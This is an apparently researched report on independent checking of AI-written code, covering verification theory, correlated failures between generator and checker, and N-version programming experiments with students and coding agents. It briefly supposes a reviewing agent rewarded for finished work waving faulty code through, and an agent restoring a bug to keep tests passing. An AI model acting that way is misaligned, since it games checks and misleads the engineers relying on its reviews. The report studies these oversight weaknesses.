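# Independent verification of AI-generated code when the checker shares the developer's tools and assumptions

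## What does it mean to check code independently, and what can a checker share with the developer?

Independent verification means that someone other than the developer judges whether a program does what it should. Engineers adopted it for systems where a mistake could kill people or make a mission fail. *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page in NASA's engineering handbook, requires it for human spaceflight because developers may have conflicts of interest, or biases they do not notice, when they assess their own work.

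Independent checking developed when people wrote the code and other people checked it. AI models now do much of both. A coding agent (an AI model that edits files and runs programs with little supervision) can read a specification, write the program and its tests, run the tests, fix whatever fails, and report that the work is ready for release. The person approving the release sees that the tests passed, but the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

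This report uses "generator" for the person, AI model or conventional code-generating tool that wrote the code under test, and "checker" for the person, model, test suite, analyser or proof tool that judges it.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic reports these numbers about itself and concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the consequence for checking does not depend on the exact factor: if people cannot review code as fast as the model produces it, they either hold up the work or stop reading all of it. Many organisations have handed the reading to machines as well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of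 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

### Verification, validation and the oracle

Verification checks that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, while validation checks that the program serves the people who will use it. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, and describes verification as building the software correctly and validation as solving the right problem.

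Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put the difference in symbols that they borrow from Zave and Jackson. Let R be what the stakeholders require, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and P the program. The development is correct when

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R,

where "⊨" means that whatever stands on the left guarantees what stands on the right. Verification concerns P ⊨ S. Validation concerns the other half, and no comparison of the program with its specification can settle it, because there the specification is itself in doubt. Working engineers tend to run the two together as one activity. They are worth keeping apart here, because a checker can be excellent at the first and have no access at all to the second.

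A test needs an input and some way to tell whether the output is correct. The source of the expected answer is called the oracle. For a square-root routine, a test can square the output and compare it with the input. Most business software has no such formula, so someone has to work out the expected answer from the specification and write it into the test. Language models can do this too, but Sion and April point out that their answers can be wrong.

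### A refund rule, read wrongly

Take a shop whose policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A model receives the policy and a request for a function that decides claims. It counts from the order date, so the function grants a refund when

claim date − order date ≤ 30,

while the policy requires

claim date − delivery date ≤ 30.

The model then writes two tests, and both pass. In each, a customer orders goods on 1 March and receives them on 10 March. The first checks that a claim on 31 March, day 30 by the model's count, succeeds, and the second checks that a claim on 1 April, day 31, fails. The tests are careful because they check both sides of the limit, where date arithmetic usually goes wrong. They would catch the mistake of typing "less than" for "at most".

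Now someone writes a test directly from the policy. The same customer claims on 5 April, 26 days after delivery, so the expected answer is a refund. The code counts 35 days and refuses, so the test fails and reveals the error. The test's author did not have to be cleverer than the model, because the expected answer came from the policy itself, whereas the model's expected answers had come from its own reading of the policy.

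Sion and April describe the general pattern, in which the generator interprets the specification and derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests can agree with each other while both contradict the specification. This can happen without the model cheating or tuning its code to the tests.

The choice of dates matters as well as the oracle. If the second tester had picked a claim on 20 March, both rules would have granted the refund, and the faulty code would have passed even though the test's expected answer was correct. For this customer, the rules give different results only for claims made from 1 April to 9 April, which are more than 30 days after the order but within 30 days of delivery. A download arrives on the day of the order, so both rules always give the same result, and a suite of ten thousand download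 orders could not reveal the fault.

The model's own test for 1 April also causes harm, because it would fail a correct program. On that date 22 days have passed since delivery, so a correct program would grant the refund. A test that rejects correct behaviour because it encodes a wrong reading of the specification is a false oracle. If an engineer later repairs the refund function, the test will start to fail, and an agent instructed to keep every test passing may well restore the error.

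All of this is verification. Suppose instead that the shop's owner wanted 30 days from delivery but whoever drafted the policy wrote "30 days from order". The model's code would implement the policy correctly and pass every test derived from it, but customers would still lose refunds that the owner meant them to have. Only a conversation with the owner would reveal the mistake. The original policy also has a gap, because it doesn't cover a parcel that never arrives and so has no delivery date. NASA asks its checkers, among other things, how software will respond under adverse conditions, and a tester with that question in mind would probably think of the lost parcel. Code that counts from the order date doesn't need a delivery date, so the misreading hides the gap in the policy as well as the error in the code.

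### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers call checking by a party separate from the developer independent verification and validation (IV&V), and they distinguish three kinds of separation. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies chapter from the early 1990s on Space Shuttle flight software, describes each kind and the danger it guards against.

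Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their understanding of the problem without influence from the development team. With this fresh view, they can find subtle errors that the developers' own tests and reviews miss. Technical independence also covers tools, so the checkers should have their own. Where that is impractical, as with a compiler or a simulator, they should run extra tests on the shared tool to make sure it does not mask errors.

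Managerial independence means that the checkers answer to an organisation outside the one that builds the software. They decide which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which findings need action. The chapter recommends that they report to the developers and the system's management at the same time, which prevents the developers from softening bad news before it reaches management.

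Financial independence means that someone outside the development programme controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, when a project is running late, its managers can cut the checkers' funding, or put pressure on them just by reminding them that it could be cut.

In the refund case, only technical independence provides a second reading of the policy. The other two kinds of independence determine whether anyone spends time checking the refund rule and whether the finding reaches someone who can stop the release.

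Checkers can be more or less separate from developers. For its Trident submarine programme, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software and another check it, which satisfies all three conditions. Other checkers sit inside the development team, use its checklists, attend its meetings and report to its manager. The National Academies considered these checkers barely independent and warned that they may approve a faulty group decision without noticing. However, the US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

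Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to coding agents. Technical independence requires that the checker not see the generator's conversation, reasoning or tests (context independence). The checker may also be a different AI model (model independence). Managerial independence requires that the generator's control loop not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentive, because money has little effect on a program. This requires that the checker's objective not depend on the generator's success.

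### What generator and checker can share

The classical conditions concern people and organisations, and they can all hold while the two sides still have a great deal in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the case of two companies that are separate technically, managerially and financially but license the same AI model. On paper the checking is independent, yet on Ghanem's argument the two companies share the model's blind spots. Ghanem therefore breaks down what two roles can share into six dimensions, running from training data to the basis on which the oracle rests. With the reading of the specification, the test data and the incentive set out separately, the list comes to this:

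| Generator and checker share | What this induces | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | An error in the specification passes every check against it | The policy has "order" where the owner meant "delivery" |
| A reading of the specification | Code and tests agree with each other and contradict the specification | Both count from the order date |
| The model and its training data | The same idea of what normal code looks like, and so a tendency to accept the errors the generator tends to make | Both find the order date the natural place to start |
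| The conversation | The checker inherits the generator's conclusions, and any malicious instruction that got into the exchange | The reviewer reads "the window opens on the order date" and checks only the subtraction |
| The tools | A fault in a common library, compiler or test program distorts the code and the check alike | One faulty date library miscounts the days in the function and in the expected answer |
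| The test data | The same cases stay untried | Every sample order is a download |
| The incentive to pass | The checker gains from approval and has little reason to look for a failure | A reviewing agent that earns its reward for finished work waves the function through |

Most of these are matters of degree. Two models from rival companies have different makers and partly different lineages, but both have probably learned from much of the same public code, so changing vendors removes less of the overlap than it seems to. It also doesn't change the other rows of the table. A rival's model that receives the generator's tests along with the code may pick up the misreading from them, while a fresh session of the original model, given only the policy, may not. Experiments are needed to show how much each change helps in practice.

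A checker that shares almost nothing with the generator can still miss a particular error. Conventional analysers follow fixed rules instead of learning from a corpus of code, so they do not have a model's tendencies, and Ghanem expects them to restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. The refund error is outside those classes. An analyser that looks for crashes, type errors and memory leaks would find none in the function, because subtracting the wrong date is a legal operation. Detecting the error requires somebody to supply the refund policy.

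People can lose their independence as well. In Ghanem's analysis, a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before looking at the code is no longer independent of the model. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular checker and generator together. The same checker may be independent of one generator but share most of another's errors, so a good record of checking the first is little evidence of how well it will check the second.

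Anthropic reports that Claude reviews every proposed change to the company's code, and that a retrospective analysis found such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. By its account, Anthropic's engineers had written the code in question, so the analysis measured how well Claude catches human mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, and the earlier figure does not show how many of its own mistakes it would find.

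## Why do two checks that share something miss more than two independent ones?

When a generator and its checker tend to fail on the same inputs, more errors get through than multiplying their failure rates would predict. If the generator is wrong on 4% of inputs and the checker misses one error in eight, a team that multiplies the two rates will expect users to get a wrong answer on 0.5% of inputs. That estimate is right only if the checker is no more likely to miss errors on the inputs where the generator tends to make them.

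### The covariance term

Let b(x) be the chance that the generator gets input x wrong, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses that error. The chance that an error on x escapes is then b(x)t(x). Over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs in use, the escape rate is the average of this product, which statisticians write as E[bt]. The covariance of b and t is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

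E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E[b]E[t] is the product the team calculated, and the covariance corrects it. The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same inputs, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying the two rates is correct only when the covariance is zero.

This example returns to the refund function, with invented numbers. For 90% of claims, the result is the same whether the 30 days run from order or from delivery. The other 10% are late claims on parcels, where the start date changes the result and the generator and checker both tend to use the order date.

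| | Ordinary claims | Late claims on parcels | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Generator errs, b | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.039 |
| Checker misses the error, t | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Error escapes, bt | 0.0005 | 0.24 | 0.02445 |

If the two checks were independent, errors would get past both in 0.039 × 0.125, or 0.49%, of claims. The true figure is 2.4%, about five times as many, and the late claims account for 98% of these escapes. A checker that missed 12.5% of errors on every kind of claim would have the same average miss rate but would let errors through in only 0.49% of claims.

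### Measuring the overlap

Ghanem divides the observed escape rate by the rate independence predicts and calls the result the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the two checks fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The ratio for the refund function is 5.

The generator's error rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cancels. This leaves the checker's miss rate on the generator's own errors, divided by its miss rate on errors planted without regard to where the generator goes wrong. In the refund case, these rates are 63% and 12.5%. A team that tested its checker only on planted errors would believe the checker catches seven errors in eight, when it catches about three in eight of those the generator makes.

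To estimate the ratio, a team needs tasks whose correct answers it already knows from another source. The generator does the tasks, the team marks the errors, and the checker judges the work without seeing the marks. The team then plants faults of the same kinds in correct programs and has the checker judge those too. Ghanem adds fault-free programs as controls, without which a checker that rejected everything would look perfect.

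If the planted faults are cruder than the generator's own, the checker will catch a larger share of them, and the ratio will rise above 1 even if the checker and generator share nothing. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each class of fault, which reduces this problem. It also shows where the overlap lies, since a checker can be independent of the generator on memory errors but share its mistakes about access permissions. Small samples also make the measured miss rate imprecise. In the refund example, 1,000 claims would yield about 39 errors, so a measured miss rate of 63% could reflect a true rate anywhere from roughly 48% to 78%.

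A checker that has adopted the generator's conclusions from a shared conversation will also show a higher ratio, because only its miss rate on the generator's own errors rises. Ghanem proposes this measurement but reports no results. The claim that models from one family fail together when they build, defend and attack software is still a hypothesis.

### Difficulty alone makes programs fail together

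Engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming decades before AI models wrote code. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, three or five mediocre ones could make a very reliable system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that any code that guards against failures raises the same question of how likely it is to fail at the same time as what it guards.

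Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independence is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program fails on input x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs they fail together at the rate

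E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula with the same function on both sides, so the covariance is the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless practically every input is equally hard, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins. Before both coins are tossed, one of two equally likely conditions is selected at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time. Although neither coin influences the other, both come up tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

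The gap can be far larger for reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs in which the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. If five programs vote and their failures are independent, the failure rate is more than five orders of magnitude below that of a single program. Under their model, it is only about two orders of magnitude below. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs under their model, compared with five under independence. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so these figures illustrate the effect of a plausible spread and are not estimates for any real system.

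They also found that voting does harm when more than half the population fails on some inputs, because adding programs makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely. A misreading of a specification that most readers share would have this effect, and the refund rule may lead to one.

### Methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every program from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) lets the programs come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that two programs fail together then depends on the covariance between their methods' difficulty functions, which can be negative.

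Suppose that half of a program's inputs involve dates and half involve amounts of money. The generator errs on 20% of the date inputs and 2% of the money inputs. The checker misses 5% of date errors and 50% of money errors. Averaged across the two kinds of input, the generator's error rate is 11% and the checker's miss rate is 27.5%, so if they failed independently, about 3% of inputs would produce an error that the checker misses. The actual figure is 1%, because the rate is 1% for both date inputs (0.20 × 0.05) and money inputs (0.02 × 0.50). Both average rates are more than twice those of the pair in the refund table, yet this pair lets through less than half as many errors.

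The descriptions of two real methods cannot show whether they complement each other like this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini separate diversity in how people work, in the programs they produce, and in how those programs fail. Only the last matters to a checker, and different languages or tools may well produce programs that look different but fail on the same inputs.

Measuring how often two programs fail together becomes impractical when both are very reliable, which is when the measurement would be most valuable. According to the same review's calculation, engineers must observe about 46,000 demands without a failure to have 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and joint failures of two good programs are rarer still. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment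 can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

At ordinary levels of reliability, though, an experiment can refute independence. The best-known attempt is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and accepted each program once it had passed 200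 random tests. They generated different tests for each program so that a common set would not filter out common faults.

They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a 28th program, which had passed several million tests in an earlier experiment. A single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure.

The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeats the experiment with AI models, reports that 24 of the original programs failed, but the original results list 21.

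On 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. From the programs' individual failure rates, Knight and Leveson worked out the chance P that at least two of them would fail on the same input if they failed independently. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and K = 1,255 joint failures, they computed

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

the distance between the observed and the expected count in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Theirs was 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of about 126, so joint failures were ten times as common as independence allows.

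Some pairs of student programs did much worse than that. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Program 20 failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so independence predicts less than one joint failure for the pair. An engineer who used program 20 as the oracle for program 8 would have had a reference that was right on 99.9% of inputs but wrong every time program 8 was wrong. Program 20 shared only three failures with program 6, which failed 1,149 times. It would therefore have been a good check on program 6 but a very poor one on program 8, which supports Ghanem's point that independence is a property of a pair.

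Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included familiar slips. One student forgot to set a function's result on one path, so that the function returned whatever happened to be in memory. The shared faults tended to be more obscure:

- Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the computer's limited precision made it fail in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, yet it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times.
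- More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They do not think the specification was at fault, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They also found programs that failed on the same input because of apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. An input can thus be hard for several programs even when their mistakes differ, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

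Testing may partly explain the high proportion of shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests remove one-off slips most easily and leave common misconceptions behind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models the same trade-off, in which debugging can make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

### The objections and the reply

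The most committed supporters of N-version programming were Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students Michael Lyu, John Kelly and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had tested careless programming and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were inadequate, that the problem was too small, and that the programmers were students working on a class project. They cited their own experiment, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

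In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in their experiment were better than those of their critics. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in one of the UCLA studies, though they acknowledged that the UCLA study's test inputs may have been harder. The students had done their own testing in addition to the 200 tests, which were used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment. The UCLA studies had used students too. One of the Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program still failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

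Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team, which had found a single identical pair of faults, should have counted joint failures instead. Identical faults need not cause joint failures, as the cosine error shows, and different faults can cause them. The UCLA papers reported no test of whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ.

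The best answer to the objections came from a second experiment, in which NASA had twenty new programs written at four universities, with Kelly among the researchers, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had written in 1986 that their own result might not extend beyond the one application they tested. The objections about scale and students do limit how far the ten-fold figure applies to other software, but none of the objections gives a reason to expect independent failures.

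Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a tester who compares two programs before release can detect a problem even when both answers are wrong, as long as they differ. The comparison misses only matching errors, so figures for joint failure can overstate what it would miss.

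### Does voting still pay?

Knight and Leveson's figures show a considerable gain from voting, but a much smaller one than independent failures would have given. A single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million and a voting group of three on about 40, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. A designer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted, from their individual failure rates, that the groups would fail on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

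Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed these data to compare voting among several programs with spending more effort on a single one. To justify giving up voting, the single program has to be more reliable than the group. Hatton concluded, in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, that several diverse programs are significantly more reliable than even the best single one, and are cost-effective in the long run where failure is expensive.

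Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average". But a project has one particular group of programs, so it cannot count on getting the average benefit. Pairing program 8 with program 20, for example, would have given less.

Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, accepts that the gain is real but thinks it is too small to be worthwhile. He cites Lui Sha, who asked in 2001 whether a project with limited time should write three programs or perfect one, and almost always preferred perfecting one.

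Aircraft manufacturers have also disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340, though it did not rely on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because the necessary separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps protect against errors in the requirements, which voting between versions does not.

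Much of this dispute is about how much work it takes to produce another version. The students in the 1986 experiment spent an average of about 48 hours on each program. Ron and colleagues had coding agents produce 69 candidates for the same specification, which weakens the objection about effort but leaves open how often such programs fail together.

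## Do programs written by AI models fail on the same inputs?

Programs written by AI models fail on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the anti-missile specification that the students had worked from in 1986. The next month, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported on twelve models and 224 smaller problems. It also showed how much a team gains by changing the model, the programming language or the prompt.

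### The 1986 specification, given to agents

Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each agent received the original specification word for word, fifteen worked examples and a function for comparing real numbers, but no suggested algorithm.

A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main test, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Of the other 21, 12 never produced the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong answer. Derek Jones points out in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) that the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed.

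The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and their outputs were checked against a reference implementation in Python. Ron and colleagues counted failures the same way as in the 1986 experiment. By this count, 27 programs never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, about 1% of the total. The average program failed on 387 inputs, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. Jones doubts that this shows the models are better than people, because later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment did.

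At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 115 such inputs. The observed count is 3.7 times that number and 29 standard deviations above it.

### A circle that is too large

Most of the joint failures come from one mistake in geometry. Conditions 9 and 14 of the specification require a program to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the programs instead calculate the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, and compare its radius with the limit.

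The smallest enclosing circle and the circumcircle are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) form an angle of about 127 degrees at the third point. A circle with its centre at (4, 0) and a radius of 4 contains all three, and no smaller circle can, because the first two points are 8 apart. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. If the radius limit is 4.5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not. The error is larger for flatter triangles. With the third point at (4, 1), the circumcircle's radius grows to 8.5, but the smallest enclosing circle doesn't change.

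Ron and colleagues print a typical example, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. The three points above pass, since the longest distance between them is 8 and the diameter is 9. The program then calculates the circumcircle and gets the wrong answer.

The fault rarely affects the output. Condition 9 holds if any set of three suitably spaced points is too large to fit in the circle, so a mistake about one set doesn't change the output when another set really is too large. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entrance test was unlikely to catch this fault.

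Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle conditions are a poor example of that. Knight and Leveson clearly asked for points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius. The triangle above fits in a circle of radius 4.5, so the programs got the geometry wrong.

The claim that the reference implementation is a false oracle is more plausible for two other conditions, which test whether three points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a set margin. The specification's glossary allows a program to measure the angle on either side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires programs to compare numbers to six significant digits, and in borderline cases the two methods then disagree. The reference implementation uses the smaller angle, so in these cases it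 fails programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro that use the larger one. This can explain only about ten of the 429 joint failures, because the circle fault accounts for the other 419.

### Tenfold in 1986, 3.7-fold in 2026

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The lower figure of 3.7 does not necessarily mean that AI-written programs share fewer errors.

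The program with 10,469 failures lowers the 2026 figure because it accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. It adds almost nothing to the observed count, because on the inputs where it fails alongside other programs, those programs already fail together. Without it, independence would predict about 31 joint failures, and the observed count would be about 14 times that. Ron and colleagues' separate results for each language show the same sensitivity. In Pascal, the language the students used, independence predicts 2.7 joint failures and 419 occurred, 155 times as many. The Shape of Code gives somewhat different counts for each language, but they are also far above what independence predicts.

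The ratio also counts an input once, however many programs fail on it. In 1986, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, whereas in 2026, 18 of 48 failed on each of 419 inputs. If an engineer checks a program that has the circle fault against one of the other 47 chosen at random, the chance that the second program has the same fault is 17 in 47, or 36%. Every output is a yes or a no, so two programs that are both wrong about a condition give the same wrong answer, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

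The two studies also used different oracles and test inputs. Knight and Leveson's reference program had been through several million tests in earlier work, while Ron and colleagues validated theirs with 82 unit tests.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

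Voting improves results almost entirely by removing errors that only one program makes. A group of three gets the circle inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members have the circle fault. Since 18 programs have the fault, this happens in 5,406 of the 17,296 groups. Each of those groups fails on all 419 circle inputs, so the average across all groups is 131 failures (5,406 × 419 / 17,296), which equals the published mean. Among single programs, the circle fault causes an average of 157 failures and other errors cause 230. Voting therefore reduced the circle failures only from 157 to 131, while it reduced the others to almost none.

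Most of the rest comes from the one very poor program. If that program had failed the entrance test, voting would have reduced the mean from 173 to about 123, a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. The students' programs gained far more from voting. If the agents' programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Voting protects well against an unnoticed bad program, but not against a mistake that more than a third of the programs make.

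### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with one dominant fault cannot show how common such overlap is. Nogueira and colleagues started from 1,651 programming-contest problems and kept 224, dropping mainly those that were too easy, too hard or too short. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, making five attempts for each combination of language and prompt. The three prompts were a plain statement of the task, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution.

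Nogueira and colleagues discarded the programs that failed at least one of three basic tests, which were about 41% of the total. For each problem, they ran the remaining programs on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. A language model generated the test inputs, but the expected outputs came from human-written solutions.

For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If program i fails F_i of the T tests and program j fails F_j, the expected overlap is

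E = F_i F_j / T.

They subtract this from the observed overlap O and divide by the standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1)).

Suppose two programs each fail three tests out of ten. By chance they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average, so Z is 3. The formula accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two poor programs do not look related merely because both fail often.

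On ordinary tests, the average Z was 2.04, and 65.9% of program pairs had failures that overlapped significantly more than they would if the programs failed independently. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39 and the share to 71.8%. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures overlap more on difficult inputs, but much of the rise in Z comes from the larger number of tests. Two programs with identical failures have Z = √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the maximum is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 21. The averages are 68% of the maximum on ordinary tests and roughly 77% on edge cases, a much smaller difference than between the raw averages.

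Ten tests are also few for a significance test. If two programs each fail one test, they will fail the same one by chance one time in ten, yet Z is again 3 when they do. If Nogueira and colleagues used the usual threshold for a normal distribution, 65.9% is probably too high. Even so, an average so close to the maximum leaves little doubt that the programs tend to fail together.

### Hard inputs or similar models?

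Neither study's test of independence can show why the programs fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs by unrelated authors fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Z doesn't account for this because it treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure. If no program ever fails eight of a problem's ten tests, and two programs each fail one of the other two at random, they will fail the same test half the time, while the formula predicts one time in ten. Nogueira and colleagues separated edge cases from ordinary tests to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that difficulty still varies within each set.

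The students in the 1986 experiment had no language model in common, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, concluded from the students' equivalent errors that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

The other possible explanation is similar training. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, cites Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make the same oversights, and suggests that several language models may have a similar weakness. Models trained on the same public code could well have learned the same wrong formula for the circle.

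Comparing pairs of programs from one model with pairs from different models helps to separate these explanations. Both kinds of pair face the same problems and tests, so hard inputs should affect both. Nogueira and colleagues found that the average Z was higher for pairs from the same model, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases, so sharing a model seems to add to the overlap. But most of the overlap remains when the models differ, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of that is due to difficult tests and how much to common training.

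Other results also suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation:

- None of the eleven Codex programs that entered Ron and colleagues' main test failed on any of the million inputs. The circle conditions are evidently not hard for every model.
- Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, many programs ran out of time because they used a slow loop where a direct calculation would do. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models never made it.

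The manual reading also showed that one misconception can cause many different failures. In a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of the programs made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A team that looked only at which tests failed would greatly underestimate how much these programs have in common.

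The programs could also fail on the same inputs because the models copied the same code, since the contest problems date from 2021 and the models may have seen solutions in training. Nogueira and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because a memorised solution would be correct and so would not appear in a comparison of failing programs. But a model can also memorise an incorrect solution, which would appear in that comparison.

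### What each kind of variety bought

Nogueira and colleagues also measured the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain possible if the programs failed independently. To find the possible gain, they calculated how often a group would then solve a problem completely and subtracted the average member's success rate. For example, if single programs solve 80% of problems and independent voting would solve 90%, a group that solves 84% has achieved 0.4 of the possible gain.

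Groups of three realised 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The calculation again assumes that all tests are equally hard, which probably overstates the possible gain. This affects comparisons between kinds of group less, because the same assumption applies to each kind.

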